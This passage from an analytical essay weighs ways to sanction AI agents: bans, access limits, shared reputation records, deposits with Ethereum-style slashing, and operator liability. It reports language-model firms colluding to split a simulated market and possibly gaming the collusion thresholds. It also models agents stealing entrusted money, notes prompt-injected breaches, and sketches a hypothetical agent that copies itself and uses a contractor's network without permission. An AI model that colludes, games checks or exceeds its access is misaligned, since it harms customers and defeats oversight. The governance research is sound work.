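A small real case fits neither category well. In February 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, banned an agent called Abba for seven days for posting duplicate content. According to the operator's account in *When Your Agent Gets Banned* (Kalmanowicz, 2026), Abba's software restarted every four hours with no record of what the agent had posted. Each time, Abba could find the same discussion of payments between agents and recommend the company's escrow service again. Its errors were too regular to look random, and they had nothing to do with the quality of other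 agents' posts. But Johnson lists duplicate submissions as a sign of malfunction, so his protocol would probably start with quarantine.

Abba learned nothing from the ban, but the ban embarrassed the operator, who then changed the agent. Abba now has a short-term store of the posts it has answered, a long-term store for important information, and a check for repeated text before it posts. Entries in the short-term store expire after seven days, so after another ban of the same length, Abba would return without them and depend on its other safeguards.

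Kalmanowicz's company offers the same memory tools to customers, so it has a commercial interest in his conclusion that agents need memory. He gives no figures on how Abba behaved after the repair. Still, his account is a clear example of a penalty leading a person who remembered it to change an agent's design.

### What a ban limits

Suppose a platform warns an agent at its first breach, limits its request rate at the third, suspends it at the fifth and bans it at the seventh. Each breach does one unit of harm, and the platform notices every breach. The numbers are invented, since Johnson does not say how many breaches lead to each step.

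| Agent | Harm under one identity |
|---|---|
| Remembers the warning and stops | 1 |
| Forgets the warning, but reads its standing each session and stops | 1 |
| Remembers the warning and breaches at every chance | 7 |
| Forgets the warning and breaches at every chance | 7 |

An agent that breaches at every chance does seven units of harm before the ban stops it, whether or not it remembers being punished. This is the strongest point in favour of access controls, and it holds even if the operator replaces the model behind the blocked credential.

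The limit is weaker when the platform misses breaches. If it notices only one in five, the agent will commit 35 on average before the ban. Counting only recent breaches also weakens the limit. With the 50-round window from Johnson's simulation, an agent that breaches once every nine rounds never has more than six breaches on record, so it could commit about 55 over 500 rounds without being banned. A forgetful agent is unlikely to time its breaches this way, but its operator could do so deliberately.

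The most serious gap arises when new identities are free. Harm is then limited to seven units per identity but unlimited in total, so an operator with a hundred identities can do 700 units.

If each breach earns the operator g and a new identity costs c, using up a whole identity pays only if

7g > c.

A platform can therefore make identities harder to obtain or reduce what a new one can gain. Johnson's restrictions on newcomers do the latter. He admits that creating an identity costs almost nothing, and that enough newcomers with the minimum voting weight could still outvote trusted agents. He recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities, charging operators to register, and looking for suspicious behaviour patterns.

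*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests letting new agents inherit their creator's reputation. If Porter's firm had lost one agent to a ban, its next agent would start with the ban on its record. Other agents would also have to refuse service to a sanctioned agent or risk a sanction themselves, which would extend a ban beyond a single platform. Both rules need a reliable link between the new agent and its creator.

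### Restrictions short of a ban

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a wider range of restrictions. They are concerned with agents that collude, for example by coordinating their prices. A capability sanction removes something the agent can do. It may lose its channels to other agents, its access to shared memory, or the right to use certain tools. A participation sanction limits where it can work, in three degrees:

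- **Soft exclusion** keeps the agent away from valuable transactions, perhaps in a probationary pool, and puts it under closer scrutiny.
- **Hard exclusion** removes it for a fixed time or number of interactions.
- **Permanent debarment** removes it for good.

Permanent debarment extends a familiar penalty for companies. The World Bank, for instance, barred the construction company Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project. Idowu and colleagues would tighten the restrictions after repeated breaches or as the evidence gets stronger.

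Capability sanctions can also fit the breach more closely than a general suspension. If two freight agents have agreed on prices through private messages, the marketplace could block their messages but let them keep booking. This would remove their means of coordinating without interrupting service to customers.

According to *Governance by Design* (2026), agent societies have no tiers of membership and rights between full participation and exclusion, so enforcers cannot deter an agent without shutting it out. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a ladder of sanctions tied to an agent's standing as a member, from warnings and throttling to removal and confiscation of a deposit. It also proposes an internal-affairs body to check that the enforcers are consistent and proportionate, which would be useful in Johnson's design, where a single trusted program applies the sanctions.

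Idowu and colleagues write that, for every kind of sanction, it is hard to trace a collusive outcome to particular parts of a model or its training, or to show that the agent intended it. Penalties may therefore be arbitrary, or unfair to an organisation that never programmed the behaviour. Access restrictions avoid part of this problem, because a marketplace can block two agents' messages without knowing what happened inside either model. It still has to decide which agents were involved, and many agents can each contribute a little to the same result.

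They also run into the granularity problem that Hu and colleagues left unsolved, since nobody has settled when a modified agent counts as a new one. Finally, harsh penalties might lead agents to avoid legitimate cooperation as well.

Their main experimental example is a study by Chica and colleagues (2024) of pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased. However, the penalty was built into the formula from which the programs learned, so they had a lasting record of it. The result does not carry over to a language model whose weights stay the same between sessions.

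### Sharing the record

A platform's own record covers only what happened on that platform. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built a shared record called Cairn, described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. Before an agent uses a website, a tool or another agent, it can look up what others have reported. Afterwards it can add its own rating, with evidence.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and begin at 0.5 with zero confidence. A single rating of the worst possible kind lowers a new entry's score only to 0.458, so one hostile reviewer can do little damage. Eight such ratings at once would lower it to about 0.21, but the weight of each rating halves every three days. After nine days without new ratings, the eight together weigh only as much as one new rating, and the score is back at 0.458.

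Quick forgetting is a poor basis for a sanction ladder because an offender can wait for its record to fade, though quick forgetting does make sense for a tool that someone may have repaired since the last complaint. Johnson's reputation scores instead reduce the weight of good and bad evidence at the same rate, so an inactive agent with a score of 0.3 still has 0.3 when it returns. New evidence then moves the score faster.

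Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in a simulation with scripted agents, some of which always gave wrong answers. They measured detection with F1, which is 1 when a system flags every offender and nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with high scores. When agents refused to deal with anyone below a threshold, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody used the low-rated agents any more, so no new evidence about them arrived and the old evidence faded.

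Refusing to deal with offenders may still have contained them despite the low F1 score, because F1 measures how well the record identifies liars, and a liar with no customers does little harm. But a platform can't tell whether an agent has improved unless it lets the agent do something. Soft exclusion allows the agent a few closely watched, low-value jobs, which continue to produce evidence.

Shared records also depend on honest raters. In the simulation, agents that gave all their peers the worst rating did almost no damage while they were a small minority. When they approached half the population, the system flagged nearly every honest agent as bad. If identities are easy to create, a single operator could create that many raters.

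*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work, so that a good history in fixing bugs would not qualify an agent for security audits. Software would use the relevant record to decide what data and tools the agent can reach and how closely to check its work. A platform could then restrict an agent in the type of work where it has failed without restricting its other work. The framework is conceptual and is not supported by any experiment.

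### A sanction ladder in a simulated market

Since at least the early 2000s, developers have built software that enforces rules on agents from outside. One early system, AMELI, did this without depending on how the agents worked internally. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) observes that researchers in this tradition treated this independence as a property of the design, and tests it by replacing the model that the rules govern.

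In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried an enforced ladder on agents in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make the same two products, but each could make one of them at a lower cost. Earlier experiments had found that models in this position often divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

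The experimenters wrote their ladder as a governance graph, a public file that lists an agent's possible states and the rules for moving between them. A program called the Oracle compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds for signs of collusion, and another called the Controller applied the penalties.

| Step | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Public notice, no cost | Expires with time |
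| Fine | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a $200 minimum | Credits for improved conduct, or a clean record |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires with time |

Every round, each firm's context included its own standing and the other firm's, any penalties, and advice on how to recover. This is the kind of reminder a stateless agent would need. The experiment compared this setup with a market without rules and with one where the context contained only a written ban on collusion. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

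| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Collusion fell in all six combinations. The written prohibition had little effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it than with no rules (a collusion level of 3.60 against 2.93). The collusion level depends on how much the firms specialise and how concentrated each market becomes, compared with ordinary competition.

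The governance graph issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The Controller turned down 244 other requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for fines and reminders than for restrictions on access. The fines reduced the profit that each firm had been prompted to maximise, but a real platform might have no comparable loss to impose on an agent.

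We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices advised firms to diversify, which directly lowers the measure of collusion. The written prohibition also told firms not to specialise, and that instruction alone was not enough, but the prohibition didn't tell each firm where it stood or how to recover. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy the fixed thresholds without competing properly. Some firms hardly responded even to large fines. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid over $3,000 by round 25, faced a penalty rate of 100%, and had no clean rounds to count towards relief.

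These agents also retained information between rounds, because the software gave them back their own strategic notes each round, along with 30 rounds of market history. The two firms could not leave and come back under new names. An experiment closer to Johnson's proposal would delete the notes and the history, keep the public notices, and let a suspended firm register again at various prices.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested an adapted governance graph as one of eight conditions in a different market. Eighteen language-model agents bartered three goods, and an agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. The experimenters gradually added disruptive agents over 200 rounds. The condition that worked best was mediation, which let agents hand a trade to a neutral program that could make both sides deliver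 or cancel the deal. Ng and Shen then refined their attacks on mediation, and the most effective one reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3% but did not make the market collapse.

In that market, preventing a breach worked better than penalising it, which favours the harness that Hu and colleagues propose. However, a platform can mediate only what it can carry out itself. It could hold a customer's payment until Porter's freight arrives, but no neutral program can guarantee that what an agent adds to a knowledge base is true.

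## The case for making agents post a deposit

A suspension can take away only an agent's future business, and an agent created for a single job has none to lose. A deposit avoids this problem because the operator hands over money, called the stake, before the agent starts work. After a proven breach, a judge or a program confiscates some or all of the stake, a penalty that blockchain developers call slashing.

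Suppose Porter could gain 20 by cheating on one booking, and the marketplace holds a deposit of 25 from the firm. If the marketplace detects every theft, cheating leaves the firm 5 worse off. This is true even on Porter's last booking, and even if Porter never meets the same customer again. The deposit replaces the penalty in Becker's condition, so a marketplace that catches only half of the thefts has to hold more than 40.

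Deposits also remove one advantage of free names, which is that an operator can get around any limit on the harm done under each name by using more names. If the marketplace requires a deposit proportional to the money customers entrust to each agent, an operator who splits the business among a hundred names still posts the same total deposit.

A deposit still allows graduated penalties. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) defines a slashing mechanism by three procedures, which produce evidence of a breach, verify it and confiscate the money. Anyone who reads the ledger can work out how much an offender loses, from a small fraction of the deposit for a minor mistake to all of it for a serious one. The marketplace can match a penalty to the seriousness of a breach without knowing the offender's history. To raise penalties for repeated breaches, it would have to attach the count of breaches to the deposit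 account or to the firm.

### An agent with something to steal

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies how large the deposit must be when an agent can abandon its name. The model represents reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's average score (F) and the depth of the record behind it (M). Depth matters because a rating of 4.9 from three bookings should attract less business than the same rating from 2,000.

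F and M together determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each round. If either is zero, the agent gets no business. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a perfect score but a record at a quarter of its maximum depth gets half the maximum business.

Each round, the agent chooses between working honestly and taking the money. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its business and decides how much to spend on quality. Better work improves its score, which becomes

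(1 − λ) × F + λ × s,

where s is the latest feedback and λ is the weight of that feedback. The record deepens in a similar way as the agent does more business. If the agent takes the money, it keeps a share of v, loses its deposit, and starts the next round in a worse position. That may be a new name with almost no score or record, or the old name with a lower score.

The main result is that a good reputation gives an agent future fees to lose by cheating, but also increases the amount it can steal. In Friedman and Resnick's game, by contrast, a player gained 1 from defecting however much others trusted him. If Porter can take half of the money that passes through it, it can steal 5 from 10 in bookings and 500 from 1,000. An agent's largest theft may therefore come right after a long record of honest work.

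### The size of the deposit

We can find a first estimate by comparing what the agent gets this round from each choice. Leaving out spending on quality, honest work pays

f × v − a × κ<sub>S</sub> × v,

and theft pays

(θ − κ<sub>S</sub>) × v − κ<sub>R</sub>.

Here f is a fee, not Becker's penalty. The example uses invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Share of the entrusted money that the agent can take | 0.5 |
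| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of that money | 0.05 |
| κ<sub>R</sub> (kappa R) | Fixed cost of restarting after a theft | 0.1 |
| v | Money entrusted to the agent this round | 1 |
| a | Cost per round of locking up one unit of deposit | 0.02 |
| κ<sub>S</sub> (kappa S) | Deposit, as a share of v | To be found |

Theft stops paying in the short run when the deposit is larger than

(θ − f − κ<sub>R</sub>/v) / (1 − a).

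With these values, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1) / 0.98, or about 36% of the money entrusted to the agent. At that point, honest work and theft both pay about 0.043. If restarting is free, the threshold rises to about 46%.

The threshold also depends on how much business the agent has. An agent with half as much business needs a deposit of about 26%, while one with a fifth as much needs none, because restarting would cost it at least as much as it stole. A marketplace could therefore admit small newcomers without a deposit and require larger deposits as they grow, provided that restarting costs something.

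The formula assumes that the marketplace discovers every theft and always confiscates the deposit. If it catches only half of the thefts and restarting is free, the denominator falls from 0.98 to 0.48, and the deposit has to be about 94% of the money at stake. The formula also ignores future income, which is why Gatta and colleagues call it a myopic threshold. If the agent has better prospects after honest work than after a theft, the formula overstates the deposit needed.

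### What future income changes

The model counts future income, discounted by a factor β for each round of waiting. An agent with β = 0.9 values an income of 1 in the next round as much as 0.9 now. Gatta and colleagues suggest that β should be closer to 1 when customers arrive more often.

They can solve the model exactly if reputation hardly changes from one round to the next. A unit of business then earns the fee f in every round, which is worth f/(1 − β) today. Without a deposit, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if

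θ > f/(1 − β).

In our example, θ is 0.5. At β = 0.95, the stream of fees is worth 1 per unit of business, so a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. At β = 0.8, the stream is worth only 0.25, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive. For an agent created for a single job, β is effectively zero, so the short-run threshold applies in full.

A deposit can reverse the effect of reputation. In one example from the paper, an agent can steal 70% of its business and earns a 6% fee, with β at 0.9 and a capital cost of 3%. By the formula, a deposit above about 14% makes a better reputation favour honesty. Gatta and colleagues solved this case for deposits of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that with a large enough deposit, theft did not pay at any level of reputation.

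The deposit works less well when capital is expensive, because an honest agent pays to keep its money locked up in every round, whereas a thief loses the deposit once. If a is larger than 1 − β, raising the deposit can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. But in the case that was solved exactly, a larger deposit never made theft profitable at a reputation where it had been unprofitable, as long as the cost of the deposit stayed below the honest fee. The analysis doesn't settle what happens at higher costs, where a very large deposit might defeat its own purpose.

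When reputation changes faster, the exact solution becomes less accurate, so they also solved the full model on a computer. Larger deposits and more patient agents generally reduced the range of reputations at which theft was profitable. Theft was also generally less attractive when the thief had to restart under a new name than when it could keep its old name.

How that last result fits with the earlier argument about free names depends on how severely each market punishes a thief. In the numerical model, a thief that keeps its name loses only the fraction λ of its score. With λ at 0.001, a value the model uses for slow-moving reputations, a score of 0.9 falls only to 0.8991. In a real marketplace, an operator could compare the damaged name with a new one and use whichever was worth more. The model fixes this choice in advance, so it may make reputation look like a stronger deterrent than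 it is.

Gatta and colleagues prove that an agent that never steals spends no more on quality when the deposit rises, and may spend less. A larger deposit locks up more capital for each extra unit of business, so attracting business with good work becomes less profitable. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. All of these results come from a theoretical model, not data from a real market of agents.

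### Registries, escrow and payments

Developers have built or proposed several parts of such a market. Gatta and colleagues describe three that could work together.

The ERC-8004 standard, proposed in August 2025, has three registries. An identity registry gives each agent a token that records the blockchain address controlling it, along with a description of what the agent can do. A reputation registry stores feedback from clients, and each marketplace decides how to combine it into a score. A validation registry stores further evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that an agent ran a particular program.

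ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026, defines an escrow for jobs. The client pays in advance, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money or the client gets it back. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing over the web with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value.

Porter could have a name and ratings under ERC-8004, receive its fee through ERC-8183, and buy freight prices through x402. None of this would require the firm to post a deposit. ERC-8183 holds the client's payment, so an agent that does nothing loses only the fee it would have earned. Gatta and colleagues treat a deposit as a possible complement to the validation registry.

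Escrow can still reduce the deposit a marketplace needs. If it lowered the share Porter could steal from 50% to 15%, the short-run threshold in our example would fall to zero. Mediation had the same advantage in Ng and Shen's barter market, since an agent cannot steal money it never controls. But escrow helps little with jobs in which the agent must handle a client's funds or confidential data before anyone can check the result.

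### How Ethereum confiscates stakes

The largest working example of slashing comes from Ethereum rather than from AI agents. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. Its validators stake at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency, for the right to propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them.

Ethereum slashes validators only for contradicting themselves. The offences are proposing two blocks for the same time slot, voting for two competing blocks, and casting a vote that conflicts with an earlier one by "surrounding" it. Validators sign their messages, so anyone can prove an offence by presenting the two that conflict. Ethereum then removes the offender from the network and keeps its remaining stake locked for about 36 days.

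According to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, the first penalty is only 1/4096 of the validator's balance (0.008 ETH on a 32 ETH stake), and the validator loses about 0.05 ETH more over the 36 days because it can no longer do its work.

Developers raised Ethereum's initial slashing penalty in steps from 1/128 to 1/32 of a validator's stake, then cut it sharply in the Pectra upgrade, which let a single validator stake up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, one mistake by a validator of that size would have cost 64 ETH. It now costs 0.5 ETH, according to Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*. In *slashings eip 7251*, the Ethereum researcher mikeneuder argued that penalties should be high for critical attacks but should not discourage operators from merging their validators, which benefits the network.

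Eighteen days after the offence comes the correlation penalty, which grows when many validators fail together. If B is the validator's own stake, S the total stake slashed in the 36 days around the offence, and T all the stake on the network, the penalty is whichever is smaller:

B or 3 × S × B / T.

| Share of all stake slashed in the period | Share of own stake lost | Loss on 32 ETH |
|---|---|---|
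| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH |
| 5% | 15% | 4.8 ETH |
| 20% | 60% | 19.2 ETH |
| One-third or more | 100% | 32 ETH |

An isolated fault does little damage, but validators holding a third of the stake could together make the network finalise two conflicting histories. *STAKESURE* (2024) analyses an attacker who bribes validators to do this. Slashing takes a bribed validator's stake if the attack fails, so bribing enough validators costs far more than it would without slashing.

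This schedule would work badly for a market of AI agents. A lone offender with 32 ETH loses about 0.06 ETH and its place on the network, yet a single agent can steal everything its customers have entrusted to it. Faults can also be correlated because many agents run on the same model. If a provider updates that model without notice, a thousand agents belonging to unrelated firms could make the same mistake on the same day, and Ethereum's formula would then impose the harshest penalties on firms that had done little wrong. However, the formula would give firms a reason to use different models, which might make such failures less common.

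### Who has lost a stake

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings between the start of staking in December 2020 and 15 May 2023. Of these, 230 were for contradictory votes and 18 were for double proposals. The network identified about 81% of the offences within ten slots, or roughly two minutes.

By February 2024, Ethereum had slashed 414 of the roughly 1.17 million validators that had made a deposit, according to Consensys' *Understanding slashing in Ethereum staking*. In September 2025, AMBCrypto still put the total below 500. Ethereum slashed 39 validators in one incident that month, though CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* puts the number at 40. One of them lost about 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300.

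Almost all of these validators seem to have been careless, not dishonest. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical handbook by Benjamin Edgington, attributes nearly every slashing to operators who ran the same validator's keys on two machines, perhaps to have a backup. The two machines then signed contradictory messages. He knows of one exception, in which a validator attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. He also considers the first penalty, then 1/32, too harsh on small operators who had only misconfigured their machines.

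Ethereum has never had to use its heaviest penalties. The network slashed 75 validators at once in February 2021, according to ForkLog's *Since 2020, only 0.04% of Ethereum validators have been slashed*, but Edgington reports no case in which the correlation penalty exceeded zero. The old formula rounded small amounts down to zero. The threat of losing everything may have prevented large attacks, but possibly nobody would have attempted one anyway.

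The record is better evidence that a program can quickly detect and punish a narrow class of faults. It also shows that a penalty designed for attackers can fall mainly on people who make mistakes. This would probably happen with AI agents too, because they often break rules without anyone planning it.

### EigenLayer's year without slashing

EigenLayer lets people who have staked ether on Ethereum use the same ether as security for other services. Those services rely on operators, and the ether's owners choose which operators to delegate their stakes to. If an operator breaks a service's rules, the service can take part of the stake.

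However, EigenLayer launched in April 2024 with more than $13 billion in deposits but without slashing or payments to operators, as Blockworks' *Restaking protocol EigenLayer heads to Ethereum mainnet* reported at the time. The company said it wanted the marketplace to "develop and stabilize" first. It did not introduce slashing until 17 April 2025, when deposits were more than $7 billion across 39 services, according to cryptonewz (2025).

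During that year, EigenLayer charged operators nothing for misconduct, so customers couldn't infer the penalty from the size of the deposits. The co-founder of a research firm told Blockworks that owners would probably move their stakes to reflect the real risks once slashing began. The fall in deposits doesn't confirm this prediction, because both totals are in dollars and vary with the price of ether.

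Slashing is also optional. EigenLayer's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains that slashing affects only operators who join a group with slashing conditions, and the people who have delegated stakes to them. To know whether a deposit offers any protection, a customer therefore has to ask whether the service can confiscate it and for what reasons.

The new system lets an operator reserve part of its stake for a single service, and no other service can slash that part. This would be useful for agents that share an operator. Without such a rule, a firm might secure ten copies of Porter, each handling 100 in bookings, with one deposit of 36. The copies could steal 500 between them, and the firm would lose only 36.

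### Whose money it is

The agent in Gatta and colleagues' model compares its income over every future round and chooses the more profitable path. A stateless language-model agent may not do this. It has no money of its own, and it knows about a deposit only if its context includes that information.

A deposit can therefore influence the agent's conduct in two ways. The first is through the owner of the money. Porter's firm remembers how much it has at stake, and before the booking it can choose a safer model, test the prompt or limit what Porter may spend. If a customer's message later tricks Porter into sending money to the wrong account, the deposit has no effect on that act, though it may already have persuaded the firm to add a safeguard.

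The second way is to show the deposit to the agent. Porter's context could include a notice that the firm has staked 36 and will lose it if Porter diverts a payment. Like any notice in the context, the operator could leave it out. It also works only if Porter gives the loss some weight, which nothing in the economic model shows.

A deposit is a more dependable incentive when the operator supplies the money. On EigenLayer, part of the loss falls on people who delegated their ether to the operator but don't run the service. They can move their stakes elsewhere, but they may know little about what the operator is doing. Insurance that covered the deposit would weaken the incentive in a similar way, unless the insurer checked the agent or raised the premium after a breach.

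In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) design an economy in which agents post stakes and build reputations, while humans set the minimum stake. Each agent is also linked to a human who bears its sanctions, so the design doesn't depend on the agent caring about the loss.

Deposits can work even when nobody knows who an agent's operator is, because the operator still loses the money. The deposit must then cover everything the operator could gain by stealing, since the marketplace has no one to sue for the rest. If the marketplace can identify the operator, it can accept a smaller deposit and rely on the courts for larger losses, or the law can require the operator to hold capital.

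### What honest operators pay

Honest operators pay for deposits too. In our example, a deposit of 36% of bookings with a capital cost of 2% costs the operator about 0.7% of its bookings in every round, or about a seventh of its 5% fee. An operator with 100,000 in bookings would need about 36,000 in cash that it couldn't use for anything else.

Requiring a deposit favours firms that already have money, a problem Friedman and Resnick also found with entry fees. A student with a good freight agent might be unable to afford the deposit, while a rich operator could treat an occasional confiscation as a business expense. The marketplace can reduce the burden by paying interest on deposits. Gatta and colleagues also suggest accepting assets with few other uses, since the owner gives up less by locking them up.

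Mistaken penalties add to the cost. If the marketplace wrongly confiscates the deposit in one honest round out of twenty, the operator loses another 1.8% of its business on average, and about half of its fee is gone. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) describes this problem for blockchains. Stricter slashing makes a fixed group of validators behave better, but it also discourages new ones from joining, and a network with fewer validators is less secure. The best level of slashing depends on how strongly potential entrants react to the risk.

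Some networks therefore punish less serious faults by withholding income. Avalanche, for example, can reduce the rewards of a validator that is online less than 80% as much as the others, but it doesn't take any of the validator's stake. Similarly, a freight marketplace could withhold Porter's fee for a late booking and take the deposit only for theft. Losing the fee is a weak penalty for a serious breach, but it requires no capital in advance.

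### Who decides that an agent broke the rules

Ethereum can slash deposits automatically because its offences are easy to prove. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes the standard such systems try to meet, called accountable safety. If validators break the network's safety, a cryptographic proof must identify at least a certain number of the offenders, and the chance that it identifies an honest validator must be negligible.

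Few breaches by AI agents would meet that standard. A program can check whether Porter exceeded its spending limit, signed two conflicting contracts or missed a deadline, but it could not easily determine whether Porter chose a bad carrier because of a commission or because the better ones were full. EigenLayer's services have the same difficulty, and the examples in its announcement mostly concern things software can measure, such as response times and service availability.

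Hu and colleagues' proposal to bind an agent to its exact parts could make more breaches provable. If the firm declared which model and prompt Porter used, a mismatch with the digital fingerprint would be evidence that the firm had changed them without permission. The marketplace could then slash the deposit for the undeclared change without proving that any customer was harmed.

Other breaches require somebody's judgement. Under ERC-8183, the evaluator decides, and may be mistaken or biased. A client could bribe the evaluator to reject good work and return the payment. If the evaluator also controlled the deposit, the bribe could be larger, since there would be more money to divide. Burning confiscated money, as Ethereum does, removes part of this incentive but leaves the victim without compensation.

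Solana, another blockchain, has relied on collective judgement. According to Helius, honest participants can agree to restart the network and remove an attacker's stake, which lets them consider the circumstances of each case. No validator has ever lost its stake this way. The procedure takes so much coordination that it would hardly be practical for a disputed freight booking.

Deposits can also attract extortion. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) studies an attacker who can make a validator commit a slashable offence and demands money not to do so. The victim cannot withdraw the stake immediately, because leaving takes at least 27 hours and may take weeks if many others are leaving. The delay is useful because without it, a validator might withdraw its stake before anyone reported its offence.

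An attacker might need only a message to trick a language-model agent into an obvious breach. A marketplace could limit the damage by pausing the agent and taking a small part of the deposit after a first breach, then taking the rest if an investigation finds theft or the breaches continue. One of EigenLayer's examples follows this approach for routine identity checks, with a temporary cooldown before any slashing.

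## The case for punishing the operator, or a legal person built around the agent

A deposit works mainly because Porter's firm owns the money and can change the agent. The law could instead hold the firm liable for whatever Porter does, without taking money in advance. On this view, sanctions should fall on a party that remembers earlier penalties, has assets to lose, and can alter or stop the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who says the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause injuries.

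### How liability changes an agent that learns nothing

Suppose Porter, an AI agent, has a one-in-ten chance each month of sending a payment to the wrong account, which costs a customer 100. The firm's staff could test Porter every week, which would cost the firm 4 a month and lower the chance of a mistake to one in fifty. If the firm owes nothing for Porter's mistakes, it saves 4 a month by skipping the tests. If it has to compensate the customer, skipping the tests costs it 10 a month on average (0.1 × 100), while testing costs 6 (4 + 0.02 × 100). Liability therefore gives the firm a reason to test Porter, even if Porter remembers nothing and doesn't know about the rule.

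A regulator could add graduated sanctions. After the first proven breach, it would send the firm a notice to find and repair the fault. Further breaches would bring rising fines, and a firm that still didn't fix its agent would lose its licence to run one. The record of breaches would belong to the firm, so it would survive a change to Porter's model, prompt or name. Ostrom's reasons for starting with light penalties apply here too, because the firm may not have known about the fault and can learn from the notice. Abba forgot its ban from Moltbook, but its operator learned from the ban and redesigned the agent.

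The regulator must be able to connect Porter to the firm. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity and compare it to the checks banks run on customers' identities. They point out that liability also gives people a reason to hide the connection, since even a careful user would rather nobody could trace his agent's actions to him. Licensing makes hiding more expensive, because an anonymous agent loses the customers who insist on a licensed operator.

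The operator may also have done nothing unreasonable. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay, Cowen and Pearson discuss OpenClaw bots, open-source agents that anyone can run at home. Thousands of people have released one with much the same settings, and Cowen and Pearson ask whether luck alone should decide which of them is liable. Under a negligence rule, operators pay only if they took too little care, so the victim might bear the loss. Under strict liability, the unlucky owner pays however careful they were, although insurance could spread the cost.

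### When the operator cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. A firm with assets of 10 treats a fine of 100 as a fine of 10, because nobody can collect more. The table applies this to Porter, using the average monthly cost to firms of different sizes.

| Firm's assets | Skipping the tests | Testing, strict liability | Testing, negligence rule |
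|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 or more | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The firm with 10 skips the tests under either rule. The firm with 45 tests Porter only under the negligence rule, because testing then frees it from liability rather than only making an accident less likely. Shavell proved that this advantage of negligence holds generally in his model.

A poor firm may also run an agent that does more harm than good. If Porter earned 3 a month, it would not be worth running, because tests and accidents together cost at least 6. The firm with only 10 to lose would still run it, without tests, because it expects to pay only 1.

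Escalating fines are less effective once they exceed what a firm owns. A firm with assets of 10 loses the same amount whether its third fine is 50 or 500. Losing its licence may hurt more, because that takes away future income. But the owners can set up another company unless the licensing authority checks who they are.

One of the remedies Shavell considers is compulsory insurance. The firm with 10 would not buy full cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise never bear. If the law requires cover and the insurer can see whether the firm tests Porter, testing lowers the premium from 10 to 2 and is worth the effort. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm has no reason to test.

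Another remedy is to require minimum assets, but this can exclude too many people. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, though its expected losses are only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude owners who could pay the $100,000. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion. Deposits have the same drawback.

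The law can also extend liability to a richer party, such as the marketplace or the company that supplies the model. This helps only if that party can influence what the agent does. A supplier could retrain its model, but it doesn't write Porter's prompt. The threat of prison might deter an owner with no money, although Shavell notes that criminal sanctions are costly to impose.

### When nobody can find the operator

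Liability also fails if nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case where this happens because agents start other agents. A householder lets an agent speed up his internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and uses cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because some agent used a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

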